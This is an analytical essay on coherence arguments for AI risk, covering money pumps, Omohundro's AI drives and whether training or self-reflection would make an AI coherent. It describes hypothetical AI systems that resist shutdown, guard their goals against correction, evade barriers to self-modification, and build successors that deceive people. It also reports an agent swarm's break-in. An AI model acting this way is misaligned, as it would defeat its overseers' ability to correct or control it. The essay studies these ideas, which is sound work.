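# Coherence arguments for AI risk and the conflation of selection with reflection

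## Expected utility, money pumps and two ways an AI might become coherent

Coherence arguments concern how an agent's preferences must fit together. They claim that an agent that breaks the rules of expected-utility theory, the standard mathematical account of choice under uncertainty, will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. Economists and philosophers developed these arguments with human choosers in mind. Writers on AI risk later used them to predict what very capable AI systems will be like, reasoning that such a system would not keep losing in this way. Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces the idea to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro and credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with developing it.

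The prediction holds only if something makes AI systems coherent, meaning that their preferences and beliefs conform to the theory's axioms. The two possible causes proposed in the literature are pressure from outside the system and the system's own changes to itself.

### Expected utility

Someone bets on a fair coin, winning £10 on heads and losing £4 on tails. The bet's expected monetary value is the average of the two payoffs, weighted by their probabilities: 0.5 × £10 + 0.5 × (−£4) = £3.

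Expected-utility theory changes two things in this sum. Utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent wants each outcome, replace the pounds, because money is seldom the only thing at stake. Credences, the agent's own degrees of belief, replace the objective chances, which the agent usually doesn't know. The expected utility of an act *a* is then, in Bales's notation with the outcome written out slightly differently:

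EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*, *a*)

The sum runs over every possible state of the world *s*. Cr(*s*) is the agent's credence that *s* is the actual state, and U(*s*, *a*) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that state. An expected-utility maximizer picks the act with the highest total.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who thinks rain has a probability of 0.6 and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Staying dry while carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry with free hands has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 whatever the weather, while leaving it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella is now better, by 4.4 to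 4. Utilities therefore have to represent how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another, as well as how it ranks them.

An agent might do these calculations explicitly, or it might merely behave as if it did. Bales uses the weaker, behavioural reading because the difference doesn't matter for predicting what a system will do. Most people in the debate about AI do the same. A machine can be an expected-utility maximizer in this sense whether or not its code contains a utility function.

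### Four axioms and a theorem

On the behavioural reading, an observer can infer an agent's utilities from its preferences if those preferences are orderly enough to satisfy the axioms. The axioms apply to preferences between prospects. A prospect is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a 20% chance of staying dry and an 80% chance of getting wet.

- Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
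- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then it will swap B for a gamble between A and C when A is likely enough, and will keep B when C is likely enough.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, then it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B, when the alternative in both gambles is the same third prospect.

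A representation theorem proves that if an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, then some utility function exists for which the agent always chooses as though it were maximizing expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem of this kind in the 1940s. Elliott Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that the converse also holds, so an agent that violates even one of the axioms has no such representation.

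The theorem connects two descriptions of an agent: its preferences obey the axioms, and it acts as if it maximizes expected utility. It does not involve money, loss or survival. The claim that violating the axioms leaves an agent worse off comes from separate arguments.

### The taxi money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with a guaranteed loss. The example that writers on AI repeat most often involves taxis. In the version on Yudkowsky's site of explanatory articles, Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an agent has three preferences about where to be:

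1. It prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, and when in Berkeley will pay $50 for a taxi to San Francisco.
2. It prefers San Jose to San Francisco, and when in San Francisco will pay $50 to go to San Jose.
3. It prefers Berkeley to San Jose, and when in San Jose will pay $50 to go to Berkeley.

The agent starts in Berkeley and pays for three taxi rides, each of which looks like an improvement when it pays. The third ride brings it back to Berkeley with $150 less than it would have had if it had stayed there. Its preferences run in a circle, which violates transitivity, and since they haven't changed, it may well pay for a fourth ride.

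The trip counts as a loss only if the agent also wants money, or something that money can buy. Arbital explicitly assumes that the agent's preferences over cities are inconsistent but its preference for more dollars over fewer is consistent. In a companion article, Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky suggests reading the lost cash as lost time, which the agent could have spent on something else it wanted and which nobody else gains. This is closer to the original version in Steve Omohundro's (2007) *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, where a traveller drives in circles between Palo Alto, San Francisco and Berkeley, wasting time and energy. Omohundro measured the loss in four physical resources (space, time, matter and free energy), on the grounds that any activity requires them.

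A traveller that knew the whole series of offers in advance could avoid this trap. It would foresee that going on to San Jose means ending up back in Berkeley with less money, and since it prefers San Francisco to that, it would pay for one ride and stop. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) grants that foresight defeats the simple version, then constructs other sequences of offers in which an agent with circular preferences pays for something it could have kept for free, even though it foresees every offer.

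Advance knowledge matters because these arguments treat exploitability as a fault in the structure of an agent's preferences. A swindler who knows something the victim doesn't, or a bully who can make threats, may take money even from a perfectly coherent agent. Gustafsson therefore requires that the exploiter use no information the agent lacks. Under that restriction, he finds money pumps against violations of completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. Philosophers still dispute how much these money pumps together prove about agents that avoid sure losses.

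### The argument from sure losses to dangerous AI

Put together, the theorem and the money pumps yield an argument about AI risk:

1. An agent whose preferences violate the axioms is open to sure losses.
2. Advanced AI systems will not keep incurring such losses.
3. So advanced AI systems will satisfy the axioms and behave as expected-utility maximizers.
4. Expected-utility maximizers pursue their goals in ways that are dangerous to people.

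Step 4 introduces the danger, which Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, illustrated with a robot whose only goal is to win games of chess. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Extra hardware and energy would help it win more games, so it also has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid hurting anyone in the process. Such a robot can be dangerous without anyone programming it to be hostile. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Step 4 needs a separate defence, because an observer who is free to choose any utility function can describe any behaviour as maximizing one.

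Step 2 is a prediction about what real machines will come to be like, and neither the theorem nor the money pumps establish it. It looks like the least controversial of the four steps because a superb strategist would presumably notice that it keeps paying for taxis and getting nowhere. But a money pump shows only that an incoherent agent would lose money if it faced some possible series of offers. It doesn't show that anyone will make those offers, or that the agent would change if they did. Gustafsson aims to show that certain preferences are irrational, and an agent can be irrational for its entire life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes expected-utility theory as an account of how people should decide from its use as a prediction of how they do decide, and reports that the predictions fail in many real situations. People are fairly competent despite not always deciding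 as the theory predicts.

Omohundro saw part of the difficulty in 2007, when he remarked that it is hard to argue that an AI system with a complicated history must obey some particular list of axioms. It is easier to argue that the system will lose something by disobeying them, so he restated the axioms in terms of "vulnerabilities", places where a system uses up resources for no benefit by its own lights. This is an improvement, since a loss at least gives somebody a motive to change things, but it still doesn't provide a mechanism for the change. In the same talk he described a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival. The bird flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month, keeping its preference despite the wasted effort.

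Katja Grace argues in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) that an entity can keep a trait even if the trait makes it vulnerable to loss. To make itself coherent, she argues, an entity must be able to detect its inconsistency, stand to lose enough to make fixing it worthwhile, treat the prospect of loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to alter its own preferences. Alternatively, an outsider with power over the entity, such as its creator, might meet similar conditions and make the change. Grace thinks there is generally some pressure towards coherence, but its strength is unknown and it may often be too weak to matter.

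### What would cause an AI to become coherent?

The selection route is the claim that outside forces, whether training, designers' choices or market survival, will make an AI system coherent. The reflection route is the claim that an AI system will examine its own preferences and make itself or its successors coherent. A successor is a later AI system that an earlier one builds or trains.

Suppose the taxi agent is software that a company uses to book travel. On the selection route, the company sees the $150 bill and retrains the software until such bills stop, or a rival whose software spends less drives the company out of the market. The software need not understand any of this. On the reflection route, the software notices that it has paid three fares and ended up where it started, works out that it cannot satisfy all three of its preferences together, and gives one up. This is self-modification,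 a deliberate change by a system to its own preferences, decision procedure or code.

Omohundro compared the two causes in his 2008 talk and thought they differed in which irrationalities they would remove. Rival traders and rival species punish only the irrationalities they are currently exploiting. The bird fits this pattern. Its species evolved without shiny bumpers around, so selection never favored males that ignored them over males that attacked them. A self-improving AI, he argued, would look for every vulnerability it might have, including ones no competitor had found, and would remove them all if doing so did not take too many resources.

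Other writers weight the two causes differently. Arbital lists them together, saying that the agent may recognize its own waste and modify itself, or its programmers may object to paying for circular taxi rides. Reinforcement or a fitness criterion would also favor coherence. Bales observes that early work often relied on self-modification, but he finds it unclear whether AI systems would rewrite themselves to avoid exploitation. He instead examines an argument based on the development process, which includes engineers' work to make systems more capable, selection among the results, and the use of AI to improve AI.

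## The view that an AI will make itself coherent

In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) argues that self-improving AI systems can be predicted because they all converge on one architecture, the expected-utility maximizer, even though people who understand a system's current version may not understand the version it turns itself into. That paper gives the full argument, with a mathematical appendix. A few months later, in *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro aimed to present the argument as directly as possible. He starts with a system that merely has a goal and ends with one that guards an explicit utility function.

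### From a goal to a guarded utility function

Omohundro (2007), in *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, argued that any AI, whatever its goal, will be under great pressure to improve itself. The argument applies to any system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whether it is a neural network, a theorem prover or the product of a genetic algorithm. If the system is powerful enough, it can change its own software and hardware, and these changes are unusually useful because they can improve many later actions. For example, a chess program that finds a faster way to search through positions improves all its future moves, whereas thinking longer about one move improves only that move.

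Mistakes in self-modification last as long as improvements do. If a program accidentally changed its goal, everything it did afterwards would be spoiled by the standard of its current goal. In his 2008 talk, Omohundro therefore expected such systems to deliberate carefully and build detailed models of their own workings before changing anything.

A system that studies itself in this way may find that its programmers left its goal implicit in some complicated algorithm. That would be enough for a system that never changed, but this one can foresee that its later versions will modify themselves too, and they can serve its present goal only if they can tell what it is. Its goals may also conflict. A robot that values both chess and checkers has to decide how many games of one are worth a game of the other, and a utility function specifies that exchange rate. Omohundro also imagined an agent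 that loves books until a mutation, or a suggestion from an arsonist, gives it the goal of burning them. He thought an agent would want its goals clearly defined to prevent this.

This reason for writing goals down is separate from the representation theorem, which shows only that a coherent agent behaves as if it had a utility function. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critical review of Omohundro's predictions, objects that the theorem does not directly imply that an AI will be driven to become an expected-utility maximizer. The concern about later versions partly answers this objection by giving the system a practical motive to state its goals. But a system could state its goals clearly and still have circular goals, so something else has to remove the circularity.

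Omohundro answers that the system will look for its own vulnerabilities, which can lie in its beliefs as well as its preferences. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that a coin will land heads and a credence of 0.6 that it will land tails. The agent will pay £6 for a ticket worth £10 on heads, and another £6 for a ticket worth £10 on tails. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects £12 and pays out £10 however the coin lands. The agent can prevent this loss by lowering its credences until they add up to 1, and if it examines its own beliefs, it can do so before it meets a bookmaker.

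Omohundro took the theorem to show that a system with no such vulnerabilities left must behave as an expected-utility maximizer. He allowed that real systems might only come close, since repairs take resources. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he restated the argument, describing rational systems as "a kind of attracting surface" that self-improving systems move closer to as they gain resources.

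In the last step, the system protects its utility function, because it judges any proposed change by the function it already has. If someone offered to make the chess robot value checkers too, the robot would refuse because it would expect to play less chess, which is all it now cares about. Omohundro allowed for a few exceptions. A system might delete parts of a very large utility function to save storage if it expected never to use them. It might also add a taste for revenge and reveal this to its rivals as a deterrent, a case he credited to Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk. In both cases, the system's current utility function favors the change.

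An incoherent system has reasons to change its preferences, but once it is coherent, it has reasons to resist further change. If Omohundro is right, people have the most influence over a system's goals at the beginning, which is why he urged designers to choose those goals very carefully.

### What the system needs in order to repair itself

Grace's conditions for self-repair, described earlier, apply to any entity. An agent needs similar abilities to take Omohundro's steps, and the taxi example shows how much each step requires.

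- A self-model. The agent needs an accurate picture of its own preferences as well as of the cities and the fares. It has to trace the missing $150 to the way its three preferences fit together. Otherwise it might blame the taxi company.
- A way to recognize a loss as a loss. To see the waste, the agent must compare where it began with where it ended, and its preference for more money has to be in good order already. To catch a fault that has not yet cost anything, it must also work out what would happen in situations it has never met.
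- Access to its own workings. The agent has to be able to change one preference without damaging the others, and to check that the change did what it intended.
- A motive. Besides minding the losses enough to act on them, the agent has to prefer losing one of its present preferences to going on paying for all three.

A system needs self-modelling and access from the first step onwards, because it can't safely improve itself without them. It most needs to recognize losses when it removes its vulnerabilities. It needs a motive throughout, which Omohundro derives from the system's original goal.

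He defined a self-improving system as having the first and third of these abilities, so he did not have to argue that it has them. In the Stanford talk, such a system has formal models of its own program, its programming language, the logic it reasons in and the hardware it runs on, and it can change every aspect of itself. This makes it well placed to find its own faults. But the conclusion is meant to cover all sufficiently powerful AI, including systems that begin with none of these abilities, so the argument depends heavily on the earlier claim that every AI will want to become self-improving and will succeed.

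Omohundro defended that claim by arguing that attempts to prevent self-improvement would fail. If the operating system blocked access to the machine code, an intelligent system would look for a way around the barrier. It could run improved code on top of its original program or hire outsiders to act for it. If its designers gave it a revulsion to changing its own code, it could build a separate agent to do the computations it could not bring itself to do.

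These workarounds show that a capable system with a strong motive would be hard to stop, but not that it would have the motive. As evidence for the motive, Omohundro (2008) appealed to human beings, who do not understand their own mental "machine code" and can barely alter their hardware, yet have invented cognitive behavioral therapy, hypnosis and a range of drugs to improve themselves. In his talk he added that Americans and others support a self-help industry worth $8 billion. *AI prediction case study 5* replies that some people have no wish to improve themselves in this sense, which is either evidence against a universal drive or a sign that Omohundro's idea of self-improvement is too narrow. The comparison is also weak because people who take up therapy or exercise usually want to feel or perform better, and very few set out to make their preferences transitive.

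### Why the argument looked natural in 2007

Omohundro had in mind software that understood and rewrote itself. His company, Self-Aware Systems, was trying to build it, and in 2007 he presented his conclusions about AI in general alongside that work. He opened the Stanford talk with failures of ordinary programming. An Ariane 5 rocket worth $500 million had exploded because a 64-bit number didn't fit into the 16-bit space its software used. In one of his own projects, fifteen researchers and graduate students had looked over about thirty lines of code for about six months before anyone noticed a serious error. He concluded that people should stop writing software and leave it to machines.

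A machine that writes software has to make choices without knowing everything that matters. It doesn't know in advance which data a program will meet, so it has to estimate which algorithm will run fastest on average. Omohundro treated these as economic decisions. Suppose the machine must divide a fixed amount of storage *S* between two programs, and wants their total running time to be as short as possible. If the first program gets *s* and the second gets the rest, the utility to maximize is

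U(*s*) = −[T₁(*s*) + T₂(*S* − *s*)]

where T₁ and T₂ are the running times of the two programs, which fall as the programs get more room. Setting the derivative to zero gives T₁′(*s*) = T₂′(*S* − *s*). At the best division, a little extra storage would speed up either program by the same amount. If another megabyte would save the first program 2 seconds and the second program 5, the machine should move a megabyte from the first to the second and gain about 3 seconds. Omohundro thought the same principle governed every resource a system could divide among its parts.

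In a machine like this, irrationality is a measurable inefficiency that ordinary optimization can fix. The machine can read its own program, calculate what a change would save and sometimes prove that the new version still does the same job. Omohundro cited a theoretical model of this process by the AI theorist Marcus Hutter. To solve a problem, Hutter's algorithm runs the best method it has found while searching for a proof that another method is better. On large enough problems, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest possible method. Omohundro granted that the result was not directly practical and that nobody had yet built the kind of self-improving system he described, though he knew of at least five groups that were trying.

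If one pictures AI this way, it is easy to imagine that a program that corrects its own wasteful code would also correct its wasteful preferences, since those are written in the same code, which it can already edit.

Large language models don't fit this picture nearly as well. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, argues that they get most of their abilities by learning to imitate human writing, and are then trained further by reinforcement, which rewards some outputs over others. He illustrates this with numbers for a difficult mathematical proof, which he made up but thinks are plausible. A model with random settings would produce the proof with a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, and imitation alone would raise this to 0.1%. Training on human or AI feedback would bring it to 1%, and training on problems with checkable answers to 30%. On these numbers, imitation does nearly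 all of the narrowing down from the vast number of possible outputs, raising the probability of the proof by a factor of 10⁴⁷. The later training raises it by a further factor of 300, which makes the model far more reliable.

Any preferences such a model has are spread across an enormous set of numbers that training has adjusted. No line of code ranks San Jose above San Francisco, and the model can't look up a preference and correct it as it might correct a line of a program. It might still repair itself by arranging to train itself further, but it lacks the easy access to its preferences that Omohundro's definition provided. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes predicts a later kind of AI that gets its abilities from reinforcement and does not imitate people. Such a system would act on explicit plans, but it too would have learned its preferences, and it might find them no easier to read.

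### Preferences that survive the building of successors

A system that can't find its own preferences may still be able to help build its successor. A later version of the reflection route relies on this possibility, so it doesn't require any system to edit itself. It concerns which preferences an AI would have reason to pass on.

Preferences over outcomes are preferences about how the world ends up, regardless of how it got there. Suppose an AI that manages a hospital wants as many patients as possible to be alive in five years, and also follows the rule "I must not deceive anyone." It now has to choose a design for its successor. A successor that wants patients to live will probably save more of them than one that doesn't, so the AI's preference about patients gives it a reason to choose a successor with the same preference.

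The rule about deception gives the AI no such reason, because it forbids only the AI itself from deceiving anyone and doesn't cover what another system does later. If a successor that is willing to lie would keep a few more patients alive, perhaps by misleading them into taking their medicine, the AI can choose that design without breaking its rule or looking for an excuse to drop it.

A rule like this can pass to the next system only if something else transfers it. The AI might have a second rule about what it may build, or instructions from its developers to copy its standards into the next system. A preference over outcomes doesn't need this addition. Similarly, in one of Omohundro's own examples, a system that feels sick at the thought of changing its code keeps its revulsion but builds another agent that does not share it.

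Small losses of this kind could add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of AI always passes on its preference about patients but passes on its rule against deception only nine times in ten. The chance that the rule survives ten generations is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, and the chance that it survives twenty is about 12%. The rule could be lost even if no system in the line changed its own preferences, because the change happens between one system and the next. Evidence that AI systems never modify themselves would therefore not count against this possibility.

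This version doesn't require the AI to have access to its own workings, which was the hardest of the earlier requirements, but the AI must be able to control what its successor will want. Human developers face the same problem with AI now. Omohundro (2013) noted that a system would be surer of its own commitment to its utility function than of anyone else's, and gave this as a reason why it would still want to preserve itself after making copies. An AI with this doubt might do the work itself instead of handing it to a successor. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) that AI systems would have reason to fear more capable ones.

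The argument also applies to fewer rules than it seems to. Many people who value honesty would think it dishonest to hire a liar to speak for them. If an AI's honesty is like theirs, it already covers what the AI builds, and the AI will want an honest successor for the same reason it wants to be honest itself. A defender of the argument can answer that this broader honesty is exactly the extra mechanism in question, and that nobody yet knows how to make it last as systems become more capable. This answer has some merit, but a defender who gives it concedes that a rule can be passed on. The remaining dispute is about how well developers can instill the broader honesty.

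Some preferences carry over easily to a successor even though they aren't preferences over outcomes. An AI might want the hospital's doctors to remain in charge at every moment until the end of the five years. This is a preference over histories, meaning whole sequences of events and actions, because taking control from the doctors and giving it back on the last day wouldn't satisfy it. Yet it doesn't refer to the AI that holds it, so the AI has as much reason to reject a successor design that would push the doctors aside as one that would let patients die. The handover therefore filters out preferences tied to the agent's own conduct, but usually preserves preferences over outcomes and impersonal preferences about how events unfold along the way.

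The filter also does not make preferences coherent. The taxi agent's circular preferences are all about where it ends up, and it could give the same preferences to a replacement built to travel in its place. To get rid of the circle, the agent would still have to notice it and prefer a successor without it, as in Omohundro's original argument. The two versions of the reflection route therefore support different parts of the prediction about AI. Omohundro's gives a reason to expect coherence, and the version about successors gives a reason to expect that the preferences left after many generations will mostly concern the state of the world rather than the system's own conduct.

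## The view that training will make an AI coherent

The selection route doesn't require a system to be able to find fault with its own preferences or control what its successor will want. For example, training could remove a circular preference without the system ever learning that it had one.

### Three sources of pressure

Bales frames the argument in terms of optimization power, a measure of the work and resources that go into making a system capable. He expects people to invest a great deal of it in any AI that rivals human abilities, and describes three sources of it.

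- Human development work. Engineers improve general techniques, for example by inventing better ways to assign reward during training, and they also train particular systems.
- Retention of the most capable systems. Developers keep, deploy and improve the systems that perform best and let the others drop. Some of this may happen inside an evolutionary algorithm, a program that produces many variants and breeds from the best. Some happens because researchers choose what to work on and money flows to whatever performs well.
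- AI used to improve AI. Existing systems can generate training data for new ones, or discover better training algorithms.

None of this work has to aim at coherence. A company that builds travel software wants cheap trips that arrive on time, and its developers may not know what transitivity is. The argument is that exploitable preferences make a system less competent, so pressure towards competence is indirectly pressure against exploitable preferences. The strength of this indirect pressure depends on how much the incoherence reduces competence. Bales thinks the argument has some force, but he doubts that it shows AI systems will avoid exploitation altogether, since full immunity has drawbacks too.

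Using AI to improve AI follows the reflection route only if the AI does it to carry on its own preferences, as when it designs a new system for that purpose. An AI that writes harder practice problems because its developers want a better travel agent also shapes another system, but it is doing an engineer's job, and the pressure on the system in training comes from outside it.

### Training away a circle

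Reinforcement learning can change a language model's preferences without the model or anyone else having to inspect them. A much smaller system shows how this could remove a circular preference.

Suppose the taxi agent consists of three numbers, its probabilities of taking a taxi out of Berkeley, San Francisco and San Jose. A training run lasts three mornings. The agent starts in Berkeley with $150, and each morning it either stays or pays $50 to ride to the next city on its circle. Its score is the number of dollars it has left at the end. It finishes in Berkeley with a score of 0 if it rides every morning, or 150 if it never rides.

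All three probabilities start at one half. Runs that begin with a ride score 50 on average, because the agent spends $50 on the first morning and an average of $50 more over the next two. Runs that begin with the agent staying in Berkeley average 100. Reinforcement learning makes a choice more likely when it is followed by above-average scores and less likely when it is followed by below-average ones, so the probability of riding out of Berkeley falls. Riding out of the other two cities also costs $50, so those probabilities fall too. After enough runs, the agent hardly ever takes a taxi.

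The agent has no model of itself and no memory of earlier runs, so it can't work out that three rides lead back to Berkeley. The training algorithm doesn't detect this either, because it only compares scores.

This depends on the score reflecting later outcomes. Suppose the company instead awards a point whenever the agent moves to a city it prefers to its current one, and ignores what the agent spends. The full circle then scores 3 and staying put scores 0, so training strengthens the circular behaviour.

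An agent that refuses every taxi isn't much use to a travel company, of course. Suppose there is a meeting in San Francisco at the end of the third day, and the company adds 100 points to the agent's score if it is there. The possible results under the two scoring rules are:

| What the agent does | Score for dollars left | Score for dollars left, plus 100 for ending in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
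| Stays in Berkeley | 150 | 150 |
| Rides once, to San Francisco | 100 | 200 |
| Rides twice, to San Jose | 50 | 50 |
| Rides three times, back to Berkeley | 0 | 0 |

Travelling in a circle scores lowest under both rules. When the score includes the meeting, the best policy is to take one taxi and stop. A traveller with the original circular preferences would do the same if it foresaw the whole series of offers, but the trained agent doesn't need foresight. The company's scoring also determines where the agent stops. If the meeting were in San Jose and worth 200 points, the best policy would be to ride twice.

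### The argument in 2026

Yudkowsky restated the argument in 2026 with fruit in place of cities and a trader who gains a penny on each swap. He wrote that the circle of trades is the theory, and that in practice almost any reinforcement learning that grades later outcomes will penalize strategies that run in circles, as natural selection does to organisms. He thinks this explains why animals mostly behave in daily life as if they ranked their desires.

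Yudkowsky was replying to the objection that an agent with preferences over histories can coherently take three taxis in a circle, because it might like histories in which it does so. He answered that training would eliminate such a preference. He is right in the taxi example, because three rides score 0 whether the agent takes them by mistake or for their own sake. Training penalizes the behaviour whichever utility function an observer uses to describe it. Critics responded that this answer relies on a premise about how developers train AI, which the coherence theorems don't supply.

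As evidence, Yudkowsky cited the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *AI #178*, the blogger thezvi attributed the break-in to a swarm of OpenAI's agents. Agents that carry out a long attack can clearly achieve some result, but this is weak evidence about whether all their preferences are consistent with one another.

### From random reflexes to coherent ones

The comparison with organisms raises the question of how selection could start from creatures with no consistent preferences. *Agency and Coherence*, a short post that its author labels "spitballing", offers an answer using a hypothetical population of replicators, simple things that copy themselves. Each has a random set of reflexes, and each reflex turns one local situation into another with some probability. Most replicators behave erratically. Some turn a first situation into a second, the second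 into a third, and the third back into the first. Others take an uncertain path to a situation that they could have reached more reliably by a different one.

A few replicators happen to have reflexes that never undo each other's effects. These replicators are more likely to reach the situation their reflexes lead to, and if that situation helps them reproduce, selection will favor them.

Suppose the replicators live in a pond with dark, dim and bright water, and can copy themselves only in the bright part. One type moves from dark to dim to bright and stays there. Another keeps cycling from dark to dim to bright and back to dark, so it spends about a third of its time in each place. The first type will leave about three times as many copies per generation. If the two types begin in equal numbers, the first will outnumber the second by about 243 to 1 after five generations, without any replicator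 having to notice that it is going in circles.

The advantage comes from reaching the bright water, however. If circling among three equally bright spots did the second type no harm, it would reproduce just as well as a type that stayed still. This selection favors reflexes that work together to reach situations that improve fitness, and has no effect on circling that makes no difference to reproduction. Coherence may also slow an agent down, and a commenter on the post pointed out that a slightly incoherent agent can beat a coherent one if it acts faster.

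*Agency and Coherence* adds that the pressure towards coherence grows once some coherent agents exist. In an environment of lifeless matter, an incoherent replicator falls into a trap only by chance. Coherent agents can set traps on purpose to take resources from incoherent neighbours. This partly answers Omohundro's doubts about selection. If a rival species had profited from exhausted birds and been able to put up mirrors, his bird's habit at the car bumper might not have lasted.

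Most machine-learning models train alone rather than among such rivals, receiving data while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them to do better. The post therefore predicts that the pressure on them will be gentler than it would be among scheming competitors, but that it will add up over enough training. Whether it does will depend partly on whether the training tasks expose the incoherence, since repeating a task that never penalizes circular preferences will not remove them.

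### How separate repairs might add up

Correcting one wasteful habit at a time doesn't obviously make an agent coherent as a whole. Yudkowsky discussed this problem in a 2021 online conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more optimistic about making advanced AI safe. In a passage that *Agency and Coherence* reproduces, he imagined an agent that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples, losing one apple overall. If it makes the same trades every week with all its apples, it will have about 11% of them (0.8¹⁰) left after ten weeks.

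Each of these trades might look reasonable alone, but in the first two together an orange is worth two and a half apples, while in the last it is worth two. An "outer optimizer", Yudkowsky's term for the process that trains the agent, can reduce the loss by changing any of the trades. If every trade eventually fits a single list of prices, no series of trades can leave the agent with less of one fruit and no more of any other. That list then serves as a utility function for fruit, even if the agent contains nothing resembling a list.

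Yudkowsky compared this with arithmetic. A person can reason about numbers for a long time and still reach a true conclusion because each step follows a local rule, even though no part of the brain enforces consistency across all the steps. He thought training could make the parts of an AI locally coherent in the same way, so that its behaviour would imperfectly approximate maximizing utility.

The comparison is helpful, but repairing trades is harder than checking arithmetic. A valid step in a proof stays valid whatever the other steps are, but changing Monday's trade to stop the loss of apples may create a new loss in another series that includes that trade. Training has to include enough of these series for the separate repairs to result in one list of prices, or it has to teach the agent something more general than the repairs.

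Elsewhere in the conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky disagreed about how general the results of training are. Yudkowsky argued that training a system to drive red cars very well would also bring it close to driving blue cars well, because the patterns that gradient descent (the usual method of adjusting a neural network) finds for one task would nearly fit the other. He was talking about abilities, but a defender of the selection route can extend the point to coherence. Going round in circles wastes effort in almost any task, so an agent that trains on many tasks might acquire a general tendency to avoid it. The agent would then avoid going in circles among hotels even if it had trained only on taxis.

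Ngo doubted that abilities and goals arise together so readily. He suggested that systems trained mainly to make predictions would lack much of the machinery that people use to pursue goals, and that an AI might become far better than people at proving theorems while having no goals about the real world. He cited GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, as some evidence, because it could do various reasoning tasks without acting much like an agent. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 relied on a vast number of memorized, shallow patterns, and that Ngo underestimated how much theorem-proving has in common with other problem-solving.

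Both agreed that human ancestors had to survive in the world all day rather than solve mathematics problems. This limits what the example of animals can show about AI, because an animal that wastes energy going in circles may starve, while a program that predicts text needn't lose anything by having circular preferences about cities. Ngo's doubt fits GPT-3 better than recent language models, which developers also train by reinforcement on tasks with checkable results. A model that keeps reverting a program to an earlier version until time runs out will fail such a task, and training will penalize the failure.

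### What the route needs from training

The selection route works only if, among other conditions, the score reflects the loss. In the taxi example, the bill lowers the agent's score. If the rides were free and quick, an agent that went round the circle would score as well as one that stayed in Berkeley, and training would not favor either. A real company might miss the loss because the taxi fares appear in another department's accounts, or because it grades each booking separately and never adds up the fares.

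The loss also has to occur during training. If an agent trains only in Berkeley and San Francisco, it may learn to handle both while its preference for Berkeley over San Jose stays unchanged. Bales notes that current methods optimize systems in a training environment, so he expects a system to resemble an expected-utility maximizer mainly in situations like those it trained on. He therefore keeps only the modest claim that development will push AI towards behaving like an agent that can't be exploited, especially in situations it is likely to meet, and more strongly where exploitation is a serious risk. General patterns of the kind Yudkowsky described would extend this effect to unfamiliar situations, but the car analogy doesn't establish how far.

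Finally, training has to be able to find a repair, which can be difficult even with three numbers. In the version with a meeting in San Francisco, suppose every probability is one half. Runs that begin with a taxi ride then average 75 points, and runs that begin with a day in Berkeley average 150, because an agent that reaches San Francisco on the first day will probably leave before the meeting. Training therefore starts by discouraging an early ride out of Berkeley, the only ride worth taking if the agent then stays in San Francisco. But the agent can't learn to stay there without going there.

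If the agent stops leaving Berkeley too early in training, it may get stuck at 150 points and almost never discover the policy that earns 200. The agent no longer pays to travel in a circle, but it misses its meetings. The company could train twenty agents from different starting points and keep the one with the highest score, which might well be an agent that learned to stop in San Francisco. Selecting among finished systems can therefore find a repair that a single training run misses.

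## How the arguments move from one route to the other

The taxi agent stops going in circles whether its owner retrains it or it corrects itself, so the story is easy to tell without saying which happened. But the two routes support different conclusions, because training corrects faults that hurt performance during training, while a system that studies itself might also correct faults that have never hurt its performance.

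A writer conflates the routes by using evidence for one to draw a conclusion that only the other would support, without giving a reason to connect them. For example, someone might point out that trading firms with wasteful software go bankrupt, which is evidence about selection, and conclude that advanced AI will search its own preferences for hidden inconsistencies, which is a claim about reflection.

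None of the writers discussed below accuses another of conflating selection with reflection, so this is an interpretation of their texts rather than an established criticism. A reader can check it by asking, for each prediction of coherence, what would cause that coherence.

### From self-improvement to designers' motives

Omohundro's early papers rely on reflection throughout. In the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives*, he claims rational behaviour only for self-improving systems, but concludes that almost all systems will protect their utility functions. This follows only if almost all systems improve themselves, a demanding premise that he does argue for.

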